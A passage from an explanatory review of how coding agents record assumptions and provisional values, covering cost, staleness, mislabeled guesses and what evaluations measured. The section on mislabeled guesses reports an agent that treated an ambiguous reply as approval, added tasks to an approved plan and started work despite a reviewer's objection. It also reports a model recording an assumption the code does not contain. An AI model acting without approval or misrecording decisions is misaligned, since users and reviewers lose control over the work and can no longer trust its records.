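The extra tokens may be the smallest drawback of keeping these records. Zheng and colleagues' notes reduced token use because they replaced most of the history, and *AssumptionMiner* needs about one more model call per program to make its list. But in three of Abdo and Brom's projects, repeat reviews that the process did not call for used about three quarters of the reviewer's tokens.

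The user's time is harder to save. The programs in the *AssumptionMiner* benchmark averaged 3.8 assumptions in about 11 lines. At that rate, a 200-line change would produce about 70 records, and few users would read them all. A shop owner mainly needs to see the guesses that affect prices, security or customers' data.

#### Records that go out of date

Records can also go out of date as the code changes. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined online discussions and 266 repositories for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They found that implementation details in a specification may help agents but make it more likely to go out of date. Participants mostly described checking a specification against the code when they finished a change, and less often afterwards.

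If a developer changes the timeout to 45 directly in the code, the record will still show the user's approval of 30. A harness could prevent this by adapting Penkov and Shen's rule to reset the source to Unknown whenever the value changes. The record should also identify the value by name, since its line number changes when someone adds a line above it.

A check can detect when some records no longer apply. El Hattami and colleagues gave agents workflows learned on version 15 of GitLab and tested them on version 18, where the pages had changed. One competing system succeeded on 34.4% of tasks with its old memory and 48.9% with a fresh start. Their own system scored about 61% either way, probably because its gates detected saved code that no longer worked. A check could also test whether the rate service still responds within 30 seconds, but it couldn't detect that the user had changed their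 mind.

#### Agents that mislabel their own guesses

The most serious risk is a wrong record that people trust. In one error that *AssumptionMiner* describes, the model listed an assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, although the code contained no expiry. Models also differ in how well they maintain records. Zheng and colleagues saw more invalid updates with a MiniMax model, and some of those updates never reached the notes.

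An agent can also record a decision that the user did not make. In the book project, the agent asked Abdo and Brom whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them. They replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as permission to replace the figures and added four tasks to a plan they had already approved. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The agent edited them and started work within two minutes without asking, and the authors later ordered it to undo the replacement.

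Quoting the user's reply in the record would have made this mistake easier to spot, but it would not have stopped the agent, which had already seen both the reply and the reviewer's objection.

### What the evaluations measured

None of these proposals has been shown to leave fewer provisional values in finished code. Zheng and colleagues, El Hattami and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues mainly measured task success, and a program can pass its tests with the stand-in rate still in place. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026), which added checks against the repository to each stage of Spec Kit, has the same limitation. A judge model's rating of the results rose by 0.15 on a five-point scale, and almost all of the repositories' tests still passed.

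| Proposal | Main measurements |
|---|---|
| *AssumptionMiner* | Assumptions found and located, size of revisions, whether revised code compiled |
| Zheng and colleagues | Tasks solved, tokens, time |
| Penkov and Shen | Whether stored numbers matched their source files |
| El Hattami and colleagues | Tasks solved, success when repeated, updates that broke something |
| Abdo and Brom | Problems reported in planning documents, undeclared file changes |
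| Ge and colleagues | Tasks solved, accuracy of forecasts |
| Taghavi and Bhavani | Judged quality, tests passed, tasks solved |

Penkov and Shen come closest to counting unsupported values. But people entered the numbers in the older studies during ordinary work. In the new studies, agents entered them under instructions written for the test, so the new record may not explain the better result.
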